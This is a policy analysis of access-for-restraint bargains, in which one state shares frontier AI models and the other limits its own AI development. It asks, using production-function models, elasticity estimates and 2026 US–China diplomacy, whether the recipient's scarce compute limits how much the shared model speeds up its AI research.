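# Compute scarcity as a safeguard when frontier AI models are shared in return for restraint

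## What the bargain trades and why compute is thought to make it safe

In an access-for-restraint bargain, one party (the provider) gives another (the recipient) access to its AI models, and the recipient limits its own AI development in return. Either party could be a company, but most of the debate concerns states, above all the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time).

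The case for such a bargain starts with the fear of an AI race. A country that expects to fall behind has reason to hurry, as does a leader that sees a rival catching up, and hurrying leaves less time for testing. Falling behind is less of a disadvantage if the lagging country can use the leader's models. But a strong model is also a tool for AI research, and the recipient could use it to develop exactly the kind of system that the provider hoped to delay. One proposed reassurance, the compute scarcity safeguard, is that the recipient has too few chips, and therefore too little computing power (compute), to gain much this way.

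### An imaginary bargain

Suppose country A owns ten million H100-equivalents and country B owns one million. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022. The unit gives a single total for a stock of different AI chips.) A's laboratories are about a year ahead of B's. The two governments sign a three-year agreement. A lets B's ministries, universities and companies use its best model, which B could neither build nor buy. In return, B promises not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP and to let inspectors into its largest data centres.

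The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Another jump of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of power, which Belfield thought possible by 2030.

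B's promise rules out training runs it could otherwise do. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that. With every chip it owns, B could therefore do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, three and a half times the cap. With a tenth as many chips, B could not have reached the cap in that time, and A would have shared its model for a promise that changed very little. A recipient with fewer chips therefore gives a provider less to fear from sharing, but it also has less restraint to offer in return.

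A could make the offer safer for itself by sharing last year's model or one limited to medicine, or by slowing the service down, logging B's queries and filtering the answers. Each of these changes would also make the offer less valuable to B.

### Whose chips do the work

With hosted access, B uses the model over a network while it runs on A's chips, so A can meter the use or cut it off. A could instead hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips, and nobody can recall the copy.

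Which form A chooses matters because AI research uses compute in three ways. Inference compute runs finished models. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often by training many small models and comparing them. Training compute goes into the new model itself. Under hosted access, A's chips carry the inference on the shared model, while B's carry the experiments and the training. Once B holds the weights, B's chips carry all three, and every copy of the model that B sets to work on research takes chips away from the experiments that the copy proposes. (Research agents, meaning models that carry out research tasks largely on their own, spare B that cost if they run on A's chips, but they spare it no experiment compute.)

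If A hands over the weights, B remains as short of chips as before, but A cannot take the weights back if B later gets more chips. Hosting the model instead lets A cut off access, but it also gives B the use of some of A's compute, which eases the scarcity the safeguard depends on.

### What counts as a gain

Uplift is the extra AI research progress the recipient makes with the shared model, compared with the best model it could use anyway. That might be its own model, a commercial service, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Suppose B's researchers would make 10 units of progress a year with no AI help, 14 with the best model already available to them, and 15 with A's. A's model gives them 5 units more than no AI help, but the uplift is only 1 unit because they would have gained the other 4 without the bargain.

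A small gap between the provider's model and the freely available ones is reassuring on this count, but it weakens the deal, because B will not give up much for a model barely better than one it can download. Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that efforts to share AI's benefits may prove redundant if markets spread them anyway, and note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. The bargain therefore works best when B badly wants the model for its hospitals and factories, but the model does little for its AI laboratories. Scarce compute is supposed to create that difference. This is more plausible under hosted access, because if B had to run the weights on its own few chips, its hospitals would be short of compute too.

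### The argument in steps

Written out, the safeguard comes to this:

1. Progress in AI research needs both labour and compute. The labour can come from people or from models that do people's work.
2. A shared model supplies labour. It supplies no compute for experiments or training.
3. The recipient is short of compute, and stays short for as long as the bargain matters.
4. Where compute is short, extra labour adds little, because ideas have to wait for chips.
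5. So the uplift is small.

Step 2 is nearly true by definition, at least if A does not also rent chips to B. The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 concerns how many chips B can use now, including any that A has not counted, and how many it will be able to use in two or three years. Step 4 is a claim about how research works, and it does not follow from step 1. A laboratory may need both researchers and chips and still get more out of the same chips when better researchers choose the experiments.

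All five steps also assume that a given stock of chips limits what a developer can do. Belfield, whose own proposals rely on controlling chips, concedes that they would be much less useful if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The same is true of the safeguard.

### A ceiling or a lead

"Small" in the conclusion needs a yardstick, and there are two that people can easily run together.

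A might fear that B will build a certain kind of model at all, such as one that can help design a pathogen or one that B could not control. A then needs an absolute ceiling on how capable B's models can be. Or A might fear being overtaken, in which case it needs to keep a relative lead, meaning the time between when A reaches some level of capability and when B does.

The first thing A puts at risk is its lead. If B is twelve months behind, the two countries otherwise advance at the same pace, and uplift makes B 10% faster, then B closes 1.2 months of the gap each year and A stays ahead for ten years. If A's own laboratories also get 10% faster by using the same model, the gap does not close. A provider that cares only about its lead can therefore accept a fair amount of uplift, provided that it gains as much itself.

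None of this reassures a provider that cares about the ceiling on B's capabilities. If both countries speed up together, the lead holds, but B reaches the dangerous level sooner than it would have without the bargain. Slower research only delays this. Scarce compute would keep B below that level only if B had too few chips to train such a model at all, however good its ideas became.

The ceiling can also hold while the lead shrinks. Suppose B keeps to its cap and the capped models are harmless, but A stops for a year to do safety work. A's lead would shrink that year even without any uplift. This case is plausible, since buying time for safety work is one of the main reasons a leader might want this bargain.

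### Proposals and objections

The closest thing to this bargain in the policy literature is "benefit sharing" done for strategic reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind the summary by Clare and colleagues, sets out three things that a leading AI state could share: the inputs to development, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; and a portion of the profits. Many calls for sharing are about poverty or national self-determination, but a leading state could also make the benefits conditional on compliance with safety standards, and could hope that sharing them makes an AI race less worth winning. Such a condition limits development only where the standards bar certain systems. According to the report, wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities, and a recipient that comes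 to depend on a foreign supplier gives that supplier a means of coercion. This is why the switch that reassures A in the imaginary case also worries B.

Belfield proposes an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This resembles the bargain in form, but its logic is nearly the opposite, because a provider that offers chips gives up the scarcity on which the compute safeguard depends and has to rely on inspection instead.

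On the eve of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argued that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, which would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He also argued that a grand bargain to end AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable, and favoured narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. His objection to trading chips does not apply to a bargain that shares models but not chips, though his objection to a grand bargain might if the restraint were broad enough.

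MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, object to sharing models. They want both Chinese access to American models and export controls kept off the agenda. They also reject any quid pro quo, arguing that each side should adopt safety measures because it sees the need for them, and that the two should compare notes. They think the two governments do not yet trust each other enough for red lines or release restrictions. They grant that Chinese institutions could make good defensive use of the latest models, but they agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that giving them access is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

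Events in 2026 showed anyone weighing an offer of hosted access how quickly a government could shut it off. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from the public. It gave access to a group of organisations that grew to 150 in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but in July still confined Mythos 5 to approved American users.

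Not everyone wants to exclude restraint from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants AI safety agreements that put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. But he too would exclude export controls, which he wants tightened.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no access-for-restraint bargain in force, only a dialogue about AI. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House summit later that month formalized the talks with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026),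 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

Expectations for that round were modest on both sides. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary drawing on people close to the Chinese negotiators, listed a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger voice for China and other countries. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of comparing methods for testing models before release and keeping human judgment in control. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month.

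Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported one result on AI, an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few.

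A new American rule on chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are. The United States is therefore working to keep Chinese compute scarce without offering its best models in exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

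## How limited compute holds down what a shared model adds to research

Step 4 of the safeguard holds that extra labour adds little where compute is short. Economists can express that claim with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research to study whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress without new chips. The formula also applies to the bargain, because a shared model adds labour to a laboratory whose chips stay the same.

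### The production function

The formula combines two inputs into a single quantity, research effort F:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, and L is labour, human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

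In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort, F, improves the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ. θ is a scaling constant, and φ determines whether proportional improvements get harder to find as the algorithms get better (φ below 1) or easier (φ above 1). The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for the losses when many researchers work in parallel. With λ at 0.7, an 80% rise in effort speeds up progress by only about 50%. The examples below set λ to 1, so if anything they overstate the gain.

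Effort has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many researchers the laboratory has. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ grows with labour and effort grows without limit. At σ = 1 effort also grows without limit, though each further researcher adds less.

Suppose γ is one half, and measure compute K and labour L in units of what the recipient has now, so that both inputs and research effort F start at 1. Suppose a shared model then raises labour tenfold while compute stays at 1. With σ near 0, effort does not rise, because each idea needs a fixed amount of compute and there is none for the extra ideas. At σ = 0.5, effort rises to 1.8, and even infinite labour would raise it only to 2. Effort reaches 3.2 at σ = 1 and 4.6 at σ = 2.58, one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

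The last column of the table adds a poorer recipient, with the same researchers but a tenth of the chips.

| σ | Effort after labour rises tenfold (start = 1) | Ceiling on effort | Poorer recipient's effort, as a multiple of its own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | none | 7.7 |

Scarce compute protects the provider only if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, the poorer recipient gains 9% and the richer one gains 82%. At σ = 1, scarcity makes no difference to the proportional gain. Above 1, labour does work that the missing chips would have done, so the poorer laboratory gains proportionally more from the model than the richer one, though it still ends up with less research effort.

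A σ below 1 is not enough, because crossing that threshold changes little. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 270, and tenfold labour then yields 2.9, only slightly less than the 3.2 at σ = 1. A provider therefore learns very little from hearing only that compute and labour are "complements".

### When the agents run on the recipient's own chips

The example so far assumes that the extra labour uses none of the recipient's compute. That is roughly true under hosted access, but a recipient that runs the weights itself has to split its compute between agents and experiments. Suppose its human staff still count as 1 unit of labour, and agents running on all its chips would do the work of 20 such staffs. If it gives agents a share s of its compute, labour is 1 + 20s and experiment compute is 1 − s.

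At σ = 0.5, the best choice is to give agents about 14% of the chips. Labour then rises to 3.8, experiments fall to 0.86, and effort is only 1.4. If the same agents ran on the provider's chips, effort would be 1.6. If each agent needs half as much compute, so that labour is 1 + 40s, the best share falls to about 11%. Effort then rises by only 9%, to about 1.5, because experiments were the main constraint.

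At σ = 1, the recipient would give agents 48% of its chips and reach 2.3. At σ = 2.58, it would give them 99%, nearly stop running experiments, and reach 6.8. It is hard to believe that a laboratory could learn almost everything by thought alone, which is one reason not to apply the estimate of 2.58 far beyond the conditions in which Whitfill and Wu measured it.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what laboratories chose to buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff, and the more laboratories responded by using more compute per employee, the easier it presumably is to substitute one for the other. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage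 divided by the price of compute, allowing for fixed differences between the companies. The slope, which is their estimate of σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

They then changed the compute input. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow as the best models do. The new input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute). The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

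Both numbers come from the same spending. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. A single operation on a chip got much cheaper during that time, so by that measure the shift is consistent with laboratories treating compute and labor as substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is priced per experiment, laboratories spent relatively more on it as it became more expensive, which is how buyers treat complements.

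Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope, yet the slope disappeared. But the data behind the raw-compute version are better.

Even those data are poor. The headcounts combine researchers with sales staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using in which year. The data on research compute are the weakest. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

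Both estimates would be biased if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time, though a ratio that was wrong but constant would drop out of the slope. The near-frontier estimate is especially exposed because, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data and the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different figure from Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, against Whitfill and Wu's one to three. Some of the gap may come from what each source counts as training, but its size shows how little outsiders know about labs'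 research compute.

The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. When only the years from 2020 on are used, it falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1. With a different method of pricing compute, it is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 have opposite implications for the safeguard. The near-frontier estimate stays near zero or falls further below it in every variant, but this stability means little for the reason just given.

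The estimates also don't match the bargain. They assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025 and that all employees are alike, so at best they measure how well people can replace chips. A recipient would be adding AI agents, which work faster than people, are better at some research tasks and worse at others, and can run in thousands of copies.

### The argument over whether compute is the limit

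Most of the writing on this question concerns a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms yield better AI systems, and progress accelerates with no new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether that can happen depends largely on σ. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and growth can explode only if φ exceeds 1. But if φ did exceed 1, human researchers alone could have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, growth can explode when φ + λ exceeds 1, a much easier condition to meet.

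The bargain can fail without an explosion. A provider could lose its lead to a rival whose research became 40% faster and never accelerated again. Evidence that limited compute will stop an explosion is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a ceiling of five times the present pace of research would stop one and still allow a speedup much larger than 40%.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute is the limit. Of the software fields it compares, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both at three to four times a year, which it says suggests that experiments matter. It also argues that decades of better programming tools have automated much of research work without causing an explosion. For σ it uses 0.7, an estimate of how well labour replaces capital in American manufacturing, and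 argues that at this value a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledges that there is no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is the fullest reply. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which in the formula with equal weights means a top speed between roughly two and a hundred times today's. Davidson thinks a top speed below ten times today's is implausible, which puts σ above about 0.77, and his best guess is between 0.83 and 1. He argues that with an unlimited supply of superb researchers, a laboratory could improve every part of its software, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failures early. Most of this has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His view is a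 judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept the low top speed.

He also objects to the manufacturing figure on statistical grounds. Researchers typically estimated such elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker when applied to the bargain, where a tenfold rise in labour is already a generous assumption, but even that rise is well outside the measured range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input becomes plentiful. If so, a recipient might gain little in the first months of a three-year agreement and a good deal more by the end.

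The sharpest disagreement is over whether a fixed supply of compute limits the number of useful experiments. Davidson argues that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than by compute itself, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. The sceptic answers that only near-frontier experiments count. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of these, because they make the frontier training run more productive by the same proportion. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

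Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a reason to discount that history. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful and relatively small ones when it is not. Progress that seems to come from better ideas may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs. A recipient with a fixed stock of chips would not have that help, so estimates from years when training runs were growing would overstate what it could do.

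Davidson's last argument is that research can advance in many ways, and only one of them has to work with little compute. Small experiments, better tools around existing models, or models that generate their own training data might be enough. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, found evidence that small experiments may fall short, because the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale tend to take the most compute to find and validate. That would leave a laboratory with little compute only the lesser improvements, unless it learned of the others from published work.

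The value of γ can matter as much as that of σ. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill set σ at 1, which puts no ceiling on what extra labour can add, and gave compute a weight of about two thirds. This weight alone cut the returns to research labour roughly threefold, to below the level an intelligence explosion needs. With the same weight, a tenfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 2.2 instead of 3.2. Spending data give the weight some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and an input's share of cost equals its weight if σ is 1 and laboratories spend efficiently.

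Davidson disagrees with the sceptics less than the length of the dispute suggests. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, where an explosion means that effective compute for training (physical compute multiplied by efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year on the same hardware. He also expects the bottleneck to take effect only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The bargain would operate early in that growth, when σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 give nearly the same result.

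### The evidence from 2026

The newest work has not produced a better estimate of σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive and list no other data on how well labour and experiment compute substitute for each other. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They think the size of any bottleneck depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, which nobody knows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in what AI systems can do separately from reductions in what they cost to run, but it leaves out experiment compute.

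Cunningham and colleagues offer a method that does not require σ. They ask how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so the survey implies a gain of about 9% a point. By the paper's rough calibration, progress would need 15% a point to accelerate on its own. At 9% a point, a shared model that scored three points above the recipient's best alternative would raise research productivity by about 30%.

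That is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research output usually rises by less than the productivity of the people who use the tools. The survey also comes from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, and if σ is below 1, a recipient with fewer chips per researcher would get less from the same model. However, the gain per point has been increasing, which would raise the figure.

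Better evidence may come from how laboratories divide their own chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%, but OpenAI did not publish the current figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research. In the example above, the best share for agents was 14% at σ = 0.5, 48% at σ = 1 and 99% at σ = 2.58. Real laboratories are more complicated than the example, but regular reports of these shares, together with what the agents cost and achieve, would narrow the range of σ considerably.

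A randomised trial would do so more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their results. Because this is expensive, AI labour could replace human labour in the trial. A laboratory could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill had already called for randomised compute budgets in 2025.

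### What a negotiator can infer

In the imaginary bargain, country B is twelve months behind country A. An open-weight model that B can download anyway would raise its research labour to five times the human level, and A's hosted model would raise it to ten times. The example assumes that labour and compute have equal weights, B's compute is fixed, and A's own pace does not change. At σ = 0.5, the uplift from A's model is 9%, so B closes about one month of the gap each year and would need eleven years to catch up. At σ = 1, the uplift is 41%, so B closes five months a year and catches up in about two and a half years, before a three-year agreement runs out. At σ = 2.58, the uplift is 70% and B catches up in under a year and a half.

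So A could accept the bargain without much worry if σ is at the low end of the published range, but would lose its lead if σ is at the high end. The evidence doesn't justify assuming the low end. The near-zero estimate depends on a ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to hold constant for lack of data, the 0.7 estimate comes from factories, and Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 is an informed guess. A cautious provider would assume σ = 1, where scarcity doesn't reduce the proportional gain and the weight of compute is the only protection left in the formula. If that weight is two thirds, the uplift in the same example falls from 41% to 26%, and the lead lasts almost four years.

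A could also measure the uplift without determining σ. It could give some teams in its own laboratories as few chips per researcher as B's teams have. Half of these teams would use the model on offer, and the other half would use the best open-weight model. After some months, the difference between the two groups' results would be a direct estimate of the uplift at B's level of scarcity. The estimate might be too low, because A's researchers lack the years of practice that B's have had at getting results from small experiments.

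## What happens to the limit as agents get better

The production function in the last section counts a shared model as extra labour, which assumes that enough mediocre agents could always replace one good one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, rejects that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, and separates how many of them AI can do from how much AI work the available chips supply. This puts a second limit on what a recipient with little compute can gain, and the height of that limit does not depend on σ.

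### Fixed compute spread over more tasks

In Tadepalli's model, research requires work on every task, and extra work on one does little to make up for too little on another. The laboratory has a fixed human staff, L, who can do any task. AI can do only a share α of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls its capability. On those tasks, AI supplies the work of X researchers, where X is the laboratory's inference compute multiplied by its efficiency, the output per unit of compute. When humans and AI work on the same task, their work adds together.

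When α is small, the agents do a few tasks and people do everything else, so the human tasks limit research output. As α rises, the staff can concentrate on fewer tasks and output grows. But the same compute now has to cover more tasks, so each automated task gets less of it. When α reaches X/(L + X), every task gets the same amount of work. Past that point, the agents have too little compute for all the tasks they could do, so people go back to some of those tasks, and output stays at L + X however many more tasks the agents master.

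Suppose country B's inference compute is worth one ninth of its research staff. The threshold is then 10%, and research capacity stops growing at 1.11 times what the staff could do alone. If the compute is worth nine times the staff, the threshold is 90% and capacity stops growing at 10 times what the staff could do alone. The table gives intermediate cases, using Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

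| Share of tasks that agents can do | Capacity if compute is worth 1/9 of the staff | If worth the same as the staff | If worth 9 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 2.00 | 4.2 |
| 90% or more | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 |

When agents can do only a tenth of the tasks, a laboratory with 81 times as much effective compute per researcher as another gets only 17% more done, because human work limits both. The difference becomes large only when agents can do most of the work. A provider with plenty of chips might therefore welcome agents that can do more of the tasks, since they would help its own laboratories far more than the recipient's.

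All this assumes that B holds the weights. Under hosted access, X is whatever A's metering allows. A can then limit B's gain with a quota, but without one, B's shortage of chips does not limit X.

"Capability" also has a narrow meaning here. If a new model does the same task better for the same compute, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency, so it raises X and therefore the ceiling. A model that doubled X would raise B's ceiling from 1.11 to 1.22, a gain of 10%, and that of the richest laboratory in the table from 10 to 19. But B's protection weakens over time. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, B's compute would be worth as much as its staff in just under two and a half years, and its ceiling would be 2.

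### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Tadepalli built the model to find out under what conditions AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. This requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both exceed one. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the most research that the staff could support with unlimited compute doubles, for the same doubling of effort. If either return is below one, each round of progress eventually enables less research than the next round requires.

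For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the estimated growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, the main input is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, and estimates from the spread of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

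Both conditions hold at the central estimates, but the efficiency condition only barely does. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges in the literature. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are weak and come from different periods.

The amount of compute does not appear in these conditions, which may be their most important feature for the bargain. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips starts lower and takes longer, but whether its progress eventually becomes self-reinforcing depends on the same two numbers. Scarce inference compute would then give the provider time but not permanently limit the recipient.

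That conclusion depends on a model that leaves out training compute and experiment compute. Tadepalli considers experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and a recipient short of chips for experiments would gain less than L + X suggests. The model also assumes that humans will always do some tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that one task. This omission could hurt the provider, because an agent with better judgement might need fewer experiments.

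### Judgement in place of experiments

An agent can save experiment compute by choosing more informative experiments, predicting a result well enough to skip the run, stopping a failing run early, finding bugs before a run starts, or extrapolating from small models to large ones. In the last section's production function, each of these has the same effect as adding chips. If an agent gets the same findings from half the compute, K in effect doubles, and so does the ceiling on research effort. This holds even when σ is near zero, which is the case where the safeguard otherwise looks strongest.

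*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the effect directly. The researchers wrote eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a small language model, and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, implemented the experiments. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed.

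The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in that trend than in any single model's score.

Uplift depends on how the shared model compares with the recipient's best alternative, and the trend is more useful for this comparison than the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). If A's model is three points ahead of anything B could otherwise use, each hour of B's experiments becomes worth about 1.6 times as much (range 1.3 to 2.0). The table adds this to the earlier example, in which an open-weight model raises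 B's research labour to five times the human level and A's model raises it to ten times.

| σ | Uplift from extra labour alone | If each experiment is also worth 1.3 times as much | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 61% | 79% | 100% |
| 2.58 | 70% | 80% | 89% | 100% |

At σ = 0.5, B needed eleven years to close a twelve-month gap when the shared model supplied only labour. With experiments worth 1.6 times as much, it would need about a year and a half. The long argument over σ also loses much of its importance for the provider, because the rows of the table draw together as judgement improves. (They meet exactly in the last column because both inputs have doubled there.)

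The real effect is probably smaller, because the problems came with quick, reliable scoring, which frontier research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. But the newer model remained roughly eight to ten times as efficient as the older one with or without the scoring, so the ratio on which uplift depends stayed about the same, though four problems are too few to be strong evidence.

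A more serious limitation is that each run used a single chip and did one experiment at a time. A score of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not that half the hardware would be enough. If Whitfill and Wu's sceptical version is right and only experiments near the size of a frontier run count, choosing experiments better would reduce how many B needs, but each one would still occupy thousands of chips.

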